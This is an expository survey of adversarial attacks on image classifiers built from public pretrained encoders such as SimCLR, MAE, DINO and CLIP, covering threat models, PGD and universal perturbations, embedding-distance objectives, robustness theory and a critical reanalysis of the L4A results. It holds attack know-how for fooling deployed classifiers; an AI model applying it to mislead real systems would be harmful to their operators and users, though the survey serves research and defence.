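# Attacks on unknown image classifiers through their public pretrained encoders

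## Public image encoders and the private classifiers built on them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, typically a few hundred to a few thousand numbers long. Training gives images of similar things similar embeddings, but no entry in an embedding means "cat" or "stop sign". Labeling an image requires a head, a small trained component that takes the embedding and picks one label from a fixed set. If g is the encoder, f is the head and x is the image, the classifier computes f(g(x)).

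Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, but training a head takes little of either. Many users therefore download an encoder and train only the head they need on top of it. Large companies have made this easy by publishing encoders such as Google's SimCLR, Meta's MoCo and OpenAI's CLIP. A firm that sorts photographs of road signs, for example, can add its own head to one of these to make a downstream model. Outsiders don't see the model's labels, training photographs or head, but they can get the encoder from the same public website the firm used.

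An attacker can make a small change to an image that causes the public encoder to produce a badly wrong embedding, expecting the private classifier's unseen head to turn that embedding into a wrong label. This attack is called downstream-agnostic because the attacker does not know the downstream task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, name CLIP among the public models that people commonly build on, and treat the weakness as one that any classifier built on such an encoder may inherit.

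### How an encoder learns without task labels

Training most of these encoders requires no task-specific labels. Contrastive training, which SimCLR and MoCo use, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently or shifting its colours. It then adjusts the network so that the embeddings of the two copies lie close together and the embeddings of different photographs lie far apart. Without the second requirement, the network could meet the first by giving every picture the same embedding.

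Self-distillation guards against that collapse differently. A student network sees one crop of a photograph and learns to reproduce a teacher network's output for another crop. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. BYOL and DINO work roughly this way. The boundaries between families of methods are loose. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) classifies DINO as a clustering method, while *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as contrastive.

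Masked-image training hides part of each picture. In the best-known version, the masked autoencoder (MAE), the encoder receives about a quarter of an image's square tiles, and a second network, used only during training, reconstructs the missing pixels from the encoder's output. Image-text training uses captions instead. CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and OpenAI trained both on about 400 million online pictures and their accompanying text, so that a picture's embedding lies near that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

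Some public encoders were trained with labels, usually the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection that has long been the field's standard test. Removing the last layer of an ImageNet classifier leaves an encoder, and the attacks of 2020 mostly used encoders of this kind.

### From encoder to classifier

A user can adapt a downloaded encoder to a task by training some or all of the classifier's weights. The lightest method is a linear probe, in which the user freezes the encoder and trains a single linear layer as the head. That layer multiplies the embedding by a table of weights to get one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. In full fine-tuning, the user trains all the weights in both the encoder and the head.

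Adapter tuning is an intermediate approach that keeps the encoder's own weights fixed and trains a few added ones. As Zheng and colleagues describe the two common schemes, LoRA represents the update to the network's attention blocks with low-rank matrices, and AdaptFormer attaches small modules alongside the fully connected layers. Both train far fewer weights than the encoder contains. For example, a mid-sized vision transformer divides an image into tiles and represents each tile as a vector of 768 numbers. Each of its attention matrices is 768 by 768, or 589,824 weights. A rank-8 LoRA update to one of them consists of two matrices with 768 × 8 weights each, for a total of 12,288 weights to train, about 2% of the number in the original matrix.

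How the victim adapts the public encoder determines how closely the attacker's downloaded copy matches the one inside the classifier. With a linear probe, the two encoders have identical weights. With adapter tuning, they are identical except for the added modules. With full fine-tuning, the public encoder is only the starting point for the victim's, so a perturbation computed on it has to work despite whatever the training changed.

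### Perturbations, budgets and patches

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too faint to notice, computed to make a network err. The usual way to keep it faint is to set a budget, written ε, which is the largest amount by which any pixel value may change. Colour values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 10, about 4% of the range. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all, and the attacker chooses the direction of change for each. The effects of these computed changes add up inside the network, whereas those of random noise largely cancel out.

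The attacker needs the encoder's weights to find the directions. They first pick a quantity to increase, such as the distance between the altered image's embedding and the original's. The gradient of that quantity shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase it. The attacker moves every value a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats the process perhaps ten or a hundred times. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Many of the attacks are variations on it, and much of the ingenuity goes into choosing the quantity.

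Running the procedure on a single image produces a per-image perturbation, fitted to that image. An attacker can also look for a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that misleads the classifier on most images. A universal perturbation is harder to find, and Zheng and colleagues argue that per-image attacks are stronger, but the attacker needs to compute the universal pattern only once and can then add it to any new image.

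A patch replaces a small area of the image with a visible pattern. The attack is limited in how much of the image it covers rather than in how much it changes each pixel. Patches suit physical attacks because someone can print the pattern and stick it to an object. Zhou and colleagues use patches that cover 3% of the image, in the bottom right corner.

### What the attacker has and lacks

Security researchers usually distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the victim network completely, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. An attack through a public encoder falls between the two, because the attacker knows the encoder but not the classifier built on it. Ban and Dong called this setting "quasi-black-box" in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022).

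| | Does the attacker have it? |
|---|---|
| The encoder's public weights | Yes |
| Surrogate images, on which to compute the perturbation | Yes |
| The image to be attacked | Per-image attacks need it; universal ones don't |
| The downstream task, its labels and its training data | No |
| The head | No |
| The weights that the user tuned or added | No |

The surrogate images need not resemble the victim's. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the encoder's training images nor the downstream ones, and by default they take surrogate images from CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Ban and Dong assume a less restricted attacker, who can use ImageNet, the dataset on which the encoders were trained.

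A per-image attack needs the image it will alter, which is not a problem for an attacker who uploads a photograph they already have to a moderation system. An attacker who wants to disturb a camera feed doesn't have the images in advance, and would need a universal pattern or a patch.

The table is also based on the assumption that the attacker knows which encoder the victim downloaded. Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, consider this realistic because many users start from a few standard models, such as those that come with the PyTorch library. But if the user doesn't disclose the encoder, the attacker has to guess. Timing does favour the attacker, who, as Ban and Dong point out, can compute a universal perturbation before the victim starts fine-tuning.

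In most of this work, any wrong label counts as success. The attacker wants f(g(x + δ)) to differ from f(g(x)), where δ is the perturbation and no entry of δ exceeds ε in absolute value. Since the attacker has no access to f, they instead try to make g(x + δ) differ a lot from g(x).

### Where the attacks came from

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted a network's internal features, while most research on adversarial images at the time targeted its output labels. They took pairs of photographs and, without using either photograph's label, changed each pixel value in the first by at most 10 out of 255 until its features at a late layer were close to those of the second. In a test of 100 random pairs on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, the network never gave an altered image its original label, and in 95% of cases it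 gave the label of the second photograph, because its later layers worked from the altered features. The attack was less effective across networks. On average, 54% of the images made on one network were also misclassified by another, mostly not with the intended label. An attacker with a copy of the victim's own encoder avoids much of this drop in effectiveness.

The following year, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for building a single pattern that changes a classifier's labels on most images. The method goes through a set of images in turn. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to the pattern and trims the sum back to the budget. Patterns computed on 10,000 images with a budget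 of 10 out of 255 changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. This "fooling ratio" counts every changed label, whether or not the original was right. On GoogLeNet, one of the six, images from most classes moved to a few dominant labels. The method needs a classifier that assigns labels, so it can't be applied directly to an encoder alone.

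Attackers soon began to target transfer learning, the reuse of a trained network for a new task. Abdelkader and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that moved an image's features towards those of a differently labelled image. The attacker had to know some of the victim's labels. *Mimic and Fool* (2019) describes an attack that needs no labels. It starts from a blank image or a fixed, unrelated picture and changes it until its features match those of a chosen photograph. A model that receives only the features then cannot tell the two apart.

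In 2020 several groups attacked classifiers without knowing their classes. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (Huan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used public ImageNet models to attack versions fine-tuned on other data. Its perturbations drove the public model's final scores away from their values on the clean image. The attack worked, but weakly, with a fooling rate of 28.73% on a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, compared with an error rate of 8.23% on clean images.

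*Headless Horseman* gives the plainest example of the frozen-encoder case. Abdelkader and colleagues froze a network trained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. (The paper calls the network ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 in another.) The attacker knew nothing about CIFAR-10, not even that it has ten classes, but had the ImageNet head that comes with the public network. For each image, the attacker chose an ImageNet class that the network ranked high but not first, and used PGD to push the image towards it. With a budget of 8/255 and 80 steps, this raised the victim's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the encoder. This classifier is so fragile that it is a poor basis for conclusions. Unfortunately, few attack papers report the comparison with random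 noise.

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that needs no head, and uses it to produce altered images for training a defence. The attack adds a little random noise to an image, then increases the distance between its features and those of the clean image step by step, within the budget. Images made on VGG-16 with a budget of 16 out of 255 cut the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2 from 100% to 14.1%, compared with 21.5% for the best rival attack that used labels. The rival did better against an ensemble-hardened version of Inception-ResNet-v2, which had trained on adversarial images, leaving 53.7% accuracy compared with 58.0%. Naseer and colleagues suggest that attacks on the label tend to push an image into a neighbouring class, whereas distorting its features moves it far from where it started. That would be useful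 to an attacker who can't see the unknown head's decision boundaries.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most later papers summarize an attack with one number, the attack success rate. Ban and Dong define it as the classifier's error rate on the whole test set after the perturbation is added to the images, and Zheng and colleagues use the same definition. The rate includes images the classifier would have misclassified anyway, as well as those the attack turned from right to wrong, so an attack that does nothing scores the clean error rate instead of zero. On the *Headless Horseman* classifier, that score would be 22.10%.

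An attack success rate of 90% on a ten-class test with equally many images of each class means that the classifier does no better than chance. If the perturbation damages the embeddings so badly that the classifier answers "frog" every time, it is still right about the frogs, which make up one image in ten, and wrong about the other 90%. Random guessing is also wrong 90% of the time on average. With k equally common classes the figure is 1 − 1/k, so 90% on ten classes is as severe a result as 99% on 100 classes.

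Real classifiers reach this ceiling. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) steers every image towards one label the attacker chooses. With CIFAR-10 as both the source of surrogate images and the downstream task, practically every altered image received that label, and accuracy was 10.21% with each of the ten encoders tested. On Animals-10, whose classes differ in size, practically every image again received the chosen label, but accuracy was 6.48%, an error rate of 93.52%, because that label was one of the rarer ones.

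A perturbation fitted to each image could in principle make the classifier wrong every time, for a rate of 100%. That takes more than destroying the embedding, because the classifier has to be wrong more often than random guessing, which misses 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% with 100. In the main experiments of Zheng and colleagues, which cover nine combinations of pre-training and fine-tuning, the per-image attack never exceeds 93.69% on a ten-class dataset, and many of its ten-class results are within a point of 90%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its results range from 98.36% to 99.62%.

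Averages over several datasets hide all this. The highest average that Ban and Dong report is 95.30%, over ten datasets, which they call close to random output. Given the number of classes in each dataset, blind guessing would be wrong about 96% of the time, so the one image in twenty on which the attack fails is roughly what chance would produce.

For a single dataset, it is fairer to measure how far an attack moves the error rate from its clean value toward the ceiling. The *Headless Horseman* attack raises the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%, about 65% of the way to total failure at 90%. Random noise covers 33% of that distance.

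## How a shifted embedding changes an unknown classifier's answer

A linear head scores class i by taking the dot product wᵢ·z of that class's weight vector wᵢ and the embedding z, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. Most heads also add a constant for each class.

Suppose class i scores highest on the clean image, and let j be any other class. The gap between their scores is the margin, m. When a perturbation moves the embedding from z to z + Δ, the constants stay the same and the gap becomes m + (wᵢ − wⱼ)·Δ. Class j overtakes class i when

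(wᵢ − wⱼ)·Δ < −m.

The attacker can compute Δ for any perturbation they try, but not m or wᵢ − wⱼ, which depend on the head.

The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so it can't fall below minus the product of the lengths. A shift Δ therefore can't flip the answer from i to j if its length is less than m divided by the length of wᵢ − wⱼ. That ratio is the straight-line distance from the embedding to the boundary between the two classes. A longer shift may or may not cross the boundary, depending on its direction.

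Take an embedding of only two numbers, (2, 1), and a head without constants whose weight difference is (1, −1). The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the weight difference has length 1.41, so no shift shorter than 0.71 can change the answer. Here are two longer ones:

| Shift | Length of shift | New embedding | Angle turned | New score gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.89 | (1.2, 1.4) | 23° | −0.2 | j |
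| (−1, −1) | 1.41 | (1, 0) | 27° | 1 | i |

The second shift is more than 1.5 times as long as the first and turns the embedding through a wider angle, but it does not change the classifier's answer because it runs parallel to the decision boundary.

Real embeddings can shift in far more directions without changing the classifier's answer. With ten classes there are only nine independent weight differences, so an embedding of 768 numbers has 759 independent directions that don't affect any comparison between classes. A random shift would have only about 11% of its length in the nine dimensions that do. However, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs only one of the nine other classes to score higher than the right one.

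### Moving the embedding without labels

Since the attacker can't compute the score gap, they work on the embedding instead:

maximize d(g(x + δ), g(x)) within the budget ε,

where d is some measure of how far apart two embeddings are. For a universal perturbation, they maximize the average of d over the surrogate images, using the same δ for all of them.

*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance for d and runs PGD with a budget of 8/255, moving every pixel value by 2/255 at each of 20 steps. The attack first adds random noise to the image, because the distance at the clean image is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there gives no useful direction. The 20 steps add up to five times the budget, so a pixel value can reach its limit and still move back later.

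The label-free attack was tested on linear probes built on DINO and its larger successor, DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, probes on three ordinary encoders had 94–98% accuracy on clean images and 1–4% on attacked ones. An attack that also used the classifier's head reduced accuracy to zero, so the label-free attack was nearly as effective without it. Accuracy under the label-free attack was below the 10% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the attack moves embeddings into regions associated with other classes rather than just scrambling them.

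The result was very different for an encoder hardened against attack. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO with a method called DeACL, which trains the encoder to keep an altered image's embedding close to the clean one. A linear probe on this encoder scored 91% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 73% under the label-free attack, but only 2% when the attack used the head. On CIFAR-100 the three figures were 72%, 55% and 3%. The label-free score therefore made the hardened classifier look much safer than it was. Most likely, as in the two-number example, the hardened encoder allows less movement overall, but some of what remains points straight across a boundary, and only an attacker with the head can find it. The label-free search may also get stuck on such an encoder and miss larger shifts.

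### Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and contrastive loss

An attack can increase Euclidean distance just by making the embedding longer. If the head adds no constants to its scores, this doesn't change the answer, because doubling the embedding, for example, doubles every score. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), a paper on training robust encoders, also argues that in a space with many dimensions, the distance between an image and its altered copy may be almost the same as the distance between images of unrelated classes. A large distance is therefore weak evidence that the attack has moved the embedding out of its class.

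The attacker tries to make the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is the cosine of the angle between them, as low as possible. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that multiplying each image's embedding by a different factor wouldn't affect it. Attacking the angle therefore suits the usual way of classifying with CLIP, which picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. It suits a linear head with constants less well, because shrinking an embedding towards zero can also change the label, which then depends mostly on the constants, and the attack ignores length.

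The angle between two embeddings also depends on where the origin is. If all of an encoder's embeddings share a large common component, the angle between any two will be small. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) therefore subtracts the average embedding of a set of images from both the clean and the altered embedding before measuring the angle. This made the attack slightly stronger on each of the four encoders compared. The largest gain was on MAE, where accuracy under attack fell from 9.2% to 6.2% on a ten-class test.

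In the same paper's experiment, turning the embedding past a right angle did not lower classification accuracy any further. Pulfer and colleagues attacked a frozen DINOv2 one layer at a time, targeting the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image. Attacking the second-to-last layer reduced the output's cosine similarity to the original embedding to about 0, and accuracy fell from 96.3% to 6.2%. Attacking the last layer reduced the similarity to −0.8, but accuracy was 7.5%.

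If an encoder's embeddings all have length 1, the same perturbation is best under Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so raising one lowers the other. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for their two measures of robustness, one of which is the square root of the other. The individual PGD steps are also the same if, as above, they use only the sign of each gradient entry.

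A contrastive loss brings in other images. Write a for the clean embedding, a′ for the altered one and b₁, b₂ and so on for the embeddings of other images. The attacker minimizes

cos(a′, a)/τ − log Σₖ exp(cos(a′, bₖ)/τ),

which means moving away from the original and towards the others. The temperature τ is a constant the attacker picks, and a small value gives the nearest of the other images most of the influence. Zhou and colleagues use a loss of this kind. They found that a large perturbation may only move images around inside their own class, and heading for other images is one way to avoid drifting into regions where no head has a boundary. But the attacker has no labels, so some of those images may belong to the original's class, and the nearest ones are the most likely to. Because it is built from cosines, the loss also takes no account of length.

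None of these objectives contains wᵢ − wⱼ, but on ordinary encoders they happen to be good proxies for the score gap.

### What theory guarantees for a linear probe

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves the no-flip rule for a linear head on any encoder. The label can't change if no perturbation within the budget can move the image's embedding further than its distance to the nearest boundary with a rival class. If some perturbation can, the label may or may not change.

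They also prove a bound for the classifier as a whole. They define an encoder's adversarial sensitivity as the largest embedding shift that any allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over a set of images. This needs no labels. The bound concerns the loss, the penalty that a classifier's training reduces and that grows as the right label gets less probability. Leaving aside a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows,

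average loss under attack − average clean loss ≤ L × C × sensitivity.

L measures the size of the head's weights, and C is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the scores. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, L is the length of the longest weight vector and C is 2. The proof assumes a linear head, so it doesn't cover a head with several layers. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum value and a limited rate of change, and that the images are drawn independently of the classifier.

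Nern and colleagues tested these results by putting linear heads on two encoders that had been through adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. The bound held in all six combinations of encoder and task, but it was loose. The measured rise in loss, divided by L × C, was about 12 to 55 times smaller than the sensitivity. The rule for single images was also conservative. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and a head for CIFAR-10, 42.2% of test images kept a correct label under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition that guarantees it. Every image that met the condition kept its correct label.

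This theory is of limited use to an attacker. It guarantees that an attack will do little damage if the sensitivity is small, but gives no guarantee either way if the sensitivity is large. Maximizing the embedding distance therefore removes the defender's proof of safety without proving that any label will change. The evidence that labels do change comes from experiments such as those on DINO.

Tuning the encoder breaks the link between the public weights and the guarantee. The theorems still apply to the tuned encoder, but with that encoder's own sensitivity, which an outsider can't compute. Nern and colleagues found that the value before tuning did not predict robustness after full fine-tuning, and the changes went in both directions:

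| Encoder's training data → task | Sensitivity, linear probe | Accuracy under attack, linear probe | Sensitivity, full fine-tuning | Accuracy under attack, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 8.93 | 3.9% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 9.0 | 63.5% |

These attacks used the tuned model's own weights. An attacker with only the public encoder can compute the shift Δ that a perturbation δ causes in that encoder's embedding, but tuning may have changed the shift inside the victim's classifier. If r(x) is the change tuning made to the embedding of image x, the victim's shift is Δ + r(x + δ) − r(x). The perturbation keeps its effect if tuning moved the embeddings of the clean and altered images similarly, and may lose it otherwise. The same holds for adapter tuning, since the added weights also change the embedding.

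*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the distance measure used in earlier theory with a contrastive loss between clean and attacked embeddings, and uses it to bound the rise in a classifier's loss. The bound also covers nonlinear heads, provided their loss changes at a limited rate as the embedding moves. The explicit version of the bound converts similarity into distance, which works only for embeddings of length 1.

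*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a smoothed one, which averages the embeddings of many copies of the image with random noise added. For any pixel change of limited Euclidean length, it proves a minimum cosine similarity between the clean and attacked embeddings. If the head compares embeddings of length 1 by cosine, the answer is safe as long as the similarity stays above √(1 − r²), where r is the same ratio as before, the margin divided by the length of the weight difference. In the two-number example, after scaling the embedding to length 1, r is 0.32 and the safe angle is 18°. Both shifts in the table exceed this angle.

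The proven protection is small. Across CLIP and two similar encoders, the average radius within which Xia and colleagues could guarantee a similarity of at least 0.5 was at most 0.514, even with extra modules trained to remove the effect of noise. By comparison, a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by the full budget of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. The guarantee also applies only to users who run the smoothed encoder, which is slower because it must process each image many times.

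### Does the encoder or the head cause the errors?

Whether an attack flips the classifier's answer depends on both the shift Δ, which comes from the encoder, and the weights, which come from the head. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tried to find out which contributes more to the damage. They compared eight ResNet-50 encoders, seven trained without labels and one with them, and measured how an attack changed the embeddings and the class scores. Their direction ratio, D, is the average turn in the score vector divided by the average turn in the embedding, with each turn measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity. Their magnitude ratio, M, is the average length of the change in the scores divided by that of the change in the embedding. A high D means that the head amplified the change in direction.

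They then tried to predict each model's loss of accuracy from D and M. For linear probes, the two ratios accounted for 56–85% of the variation between models, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, the encoder SwAV had a D of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a D of 1.5 and lost 58%. After full fine-tuning the ratios accounted for only 5–52%. SwAV's D was still 1.7, but it lost just 17% of its accuracy. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that in linear probes the instability lies mainly in the head, and that fine-tuning lets the head give steadier answers even when the embedding moves. (Confusingly, their table labels ratios above 1.5 "backbone dominant", meaning that the encoder is to blame. The definition of D supports the text rather than the label.)

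This evidence is weak because each regression has only eight models and two predictors. With so few models, even unrelated predictors would explain about 29% of the variation on average. M also depends on the scale of the embedding. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would not change the classifier's answers, but it would reduce M to a tenth of its value.

The attack is a bigger limitation. Çağatan and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step, and they warn that attacks with many steps might exploit the encoder differently. Their version followed the gradient of the classifier's own loss, so it had access to the head and would favour embedding shifts that the head amplifies. An attacker with only the public encoder can't select shifts this way. The comparison on DINO is more informative about that attacker,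 because it shows that lacking the head made little difference with an ordinary encoder but a large difference with a hardened one.

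## One perturbation aimed at the encoder's first layers

Full fine-tuning changes the whole encoder, but unevenly. Ban and Dong compared the weights of fine-tuned encoders with those of the public originals, and in all three networks they examined, the later layers had changed more than the early ones. This fits the usual account of image networks, in which the first layers detect features common to all kinds of photographs, such as edges and textures, and later layers detect features that matter for a particular task. An attacker could therefore try to disrupt the first layers and expect much of the effect to survive the victim's training.

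The measurement is open to doubt for the two ResNets. It is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all of a layer's weights. Later ResNet layers have many more weights than early ones, so their result would be larger even if every weight changed by the same amount. The third network, a vision transformer, has blocks that are all the same size, so layer size can't explain its trend.

### Making the first layer respond too strongly

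Ban and Dong's method, the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A), computes one universal perturbation δ from the first layer alone. Write g₁(x) for that layer's activations, the numbers it outputs for image x, and ‖g₁(x)‖² for the sum of their squares. The basic version minimizes

L_base(δ) = −average of ‖g₁(x + δ)‖²

over the surrogate images, with every entry of δ inside the budget. Because of the minus sign, minimizing the loss makes the activations as large as possible. "Layer" is meant loosely here. The method divides each network into five parts, and in the transformer the first part is the first of twelve blocks.

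This loss never compares the altered image with the clean one, as a distance between embeddings would. A simplified case shows why a single pattern can still work on many images. If the first layer did nothing but multiply the image by a table of weights W, then

‖W(x + δ)‖² = ‖Wx‖² + 2(Wx)·(Wδ) + ‖Wδ‖².

The first term doesn't depend on the pattern, and the last doesn't depend on the image. When the middle term is averaged over many images, it depends on them only through their average. The attacker is therefore mostly looking for the pattern that produces the strongest response in the first layer's filters, regardless of the image. This is only approximate because real first layers also contain nonlinear steps.

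In Ban and Dong's example, a photograph of a car, the fine-tuned network normally responded to distinguishing details such as the tyres and lamps. Adding the pattern raised activations across the whole image, which hid those details.

A second version of the attack includes the next layer, with a constant λ to set the balance:

L_fuse(δ) = −average of [‖g₁(x + δ)‖² + λ‖g₂(x + δ)‖²].

A third version goes back to the first layer but adds artificial images n made of random noise:

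L_ugs(δ) = −average of [‖g₁(x + δ)‖² + λ‖g₁(n + δ)‖²].

The attack uses "uniform Gaussian sampling", which draws each noise image's pixel values from a normal distribution. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it picks the distribution's mean at random between 0.4 and 0.6 and its standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1. The victim's photographs may differ from ImageNet's in brightness and contrast, and the noise is meant to stop the pattern from depending on ImageNet's values. The noise images are also close to flat grey, so they probably favour patterns that excite the first layer on their own.

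### Results on ten fully fine-tuned tasks

The main experiments used three public encoders: a ResNet50 and a ResNet101 trained with SimCLRv2, and a mid-sized vision transformer (ViT-Base) trained as a masked autoencoder. The attacker computed the patterns on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05 (12.75/255). The victims had fully fine-tuned the encoders for ten tasks. Seven involved recognizing cars, pets, food, textures, aircraft, birds and house numbers (the SVHN dataset), and the other three used the general image collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10.

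For comparison, Ban and Dong ran several older universal attacks, including the 2016 method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and a 2020 variant with momentum, in which each step partly continues the direction of earlier ones. The 2016 method needs class labels, so they fitted a linear ImageNet head to the encoder. The table gives the average error over the ten tasks, in per cent.

| | SimCLRv2 ResNet50 | SimCLRv2 ResNet101 | MAE ViT-Base |
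|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 13.6 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 0.05 added to every pixel value | 13.8 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| 2016 universal attack | 55.2 | 43.9 | 55.2 |
| Universal attack with momentum | 69.3 | 59.3 | 67.0 |
| L4A, first layer | 71.2 | 66.9 | 94.0 |
| L4A, first two layers | 72.6 | 71.9 | 94.4 |
| L4A, first layer and noise images | 77.8 | 72.2 | 95.3 |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones because the published ones don't match the ten results they summarize. For the first-layer attack on ResNet50, the paper reports 66.89%, but the ten results average 71.16%. For the two-layer attack on ResNet101, it reports 67.10%, but the ten results average 71.90%.

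The best version of L4A raised the MAE classifiers' error almost all the way from its clean level to the 96% expected from random guessing. It raised the error 78% of the way for the ResNet50 classifiers and 71% for the ResNet101 classifiers, compared with 68% and 56% for the momentum attack. On the MAE encoder, the strongest competing attack was Fast Feature Fool, an older method that raises the activations of every layer at once. It reached 77.7%.

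L4A clearly failed in some cases, which the averages don't show. On ResNet101, its best version caused only 11.4% error on SVHN and 14.6% on CIFAR-10, where the clean error was between 2% and 3%. The momentum attack caused 61.7% error on CIFAR-10.

Results for single tasks need some care, though, because several columns in the paper seem to have the wrong labels. For the MAE encoder, the paper lists 99.4% error on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% on STL-10. Both have ten equally common classes, so the error should level off near 90%. The same row has values of 90.0% and 89.6%, but under pets and SVHN. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack on an MAE encoder, they measured 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and 89.9% on STL-10. Wrong labels wouldn't affect the averages, but they might change which two tasks resisted the attack on ResNet101. Those two must still be among the three ten-class tasks, because one of the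 older attacks produced only about 7% error in each of their columns, less than the clean error on any of the other seven tasks.

Other weaknesses in the comparison do affect the averages. Ban and Dong ran each experiment only once because of the computing time, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown. They also tested each pattern at four points during its computation, after 1,000 to 60,000 steps, and reported the best result. An attacker who can't see the downstream task couldn't choose the stopping point that way.

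Results on two other encoders suggest that the first layer alone is not always the best target. On a MoCo ResNet50, the first-layer attack averaged 53.9%, compared with 54.3% for the 2016 attack, and noise images raised it to 59.7%. On a CLIP ResNet50, it averaged 81.0%, compared with 89.1% for Fast Feature Fool, and noise images raised it to 93.6%.

Varying the noise images' mean and standard deviation mattered on the SimCLRv2 encoders. When Ban and Dong varied them, the averages were 77.8% on ResNet50 and 72.2% on ResNet101, compared with 69.5% and 68.4% when all the images had ImageNet's own mean and standard deviation. On the MAE encoder, both kinds of noise gave 95.3%.

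### Does gradient alignment explain the transfer?

An attacker builds a universal perturbation by adding up steps that follow the gradients for many images. Ban and Dong define gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between the gradients for two different images. A value close to 1 means the gradients point in nearly the same direction, while a value close to 0 means they have little direction in common. They estimated it for each attack from 256 recorded gradients.

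On ResNet101, the alignment was 0.61 for the basic L4A and 0.002 for the 2016 attack. The 2016 attack caused a higher error rate than L4A on ImageNet (88% compared with 37%) but a lower one on the ten downstream tasks (44% compared with 67%). The proposed explanation is that a pattern computed on ImageNet can only be a combination of ImageNet gradients. For L4A, these gradients are supposed to overlap with the ones that would be useful on downstream images, while for the 2016 attack they are supposed to be nearly perpendicular to them.

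However, the measurements compare ImageNet images only with each other. To support the argument, the paper would have to report how similar gradients for ImageNet images on the public encoder are to gradients for downstream images on the tuned one, and it doesn't. Low alignment didn't prevent the 2016 attack from finding a single pattern that worked on 88% of ImageNet images, so it is not clear why low alignment should prevent transfer to other photographs.

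The statistical support for a link between alignment and average downstream error comes almost entirely from L4A. Across the eight attacks measured on ResNet101, the correlation is 0.71, but it falls to −0.24 without L4A. Across the six attacks on ResNet50, removing L4A changes it from 0.61 to −0.67. The momentum attack has the lowest alignment on both networks, yet it is the best of the older attacks.

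On the MAE encoder the relationship is weak even with L4A included:

| Attack on the MAE encoder | Gradient alignment | Error on ImageNet | Average downstream error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4A, first layer | 0.139 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Feature distance (Naseer and colleagues' loss) | 0.128 | 80.6% | 53.4% |
| 2016 universal attack | 0.050 | 98.5% | 55.2% |
| Universal attack with momentum | 0.005 | 97.7% | 67.0% |

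The top two attacks have nearly the same alignment, but their downstream results are 41 points apart. L4A also does well on ImageNet here, so the trade-off seen on ResNet101 isn't general.

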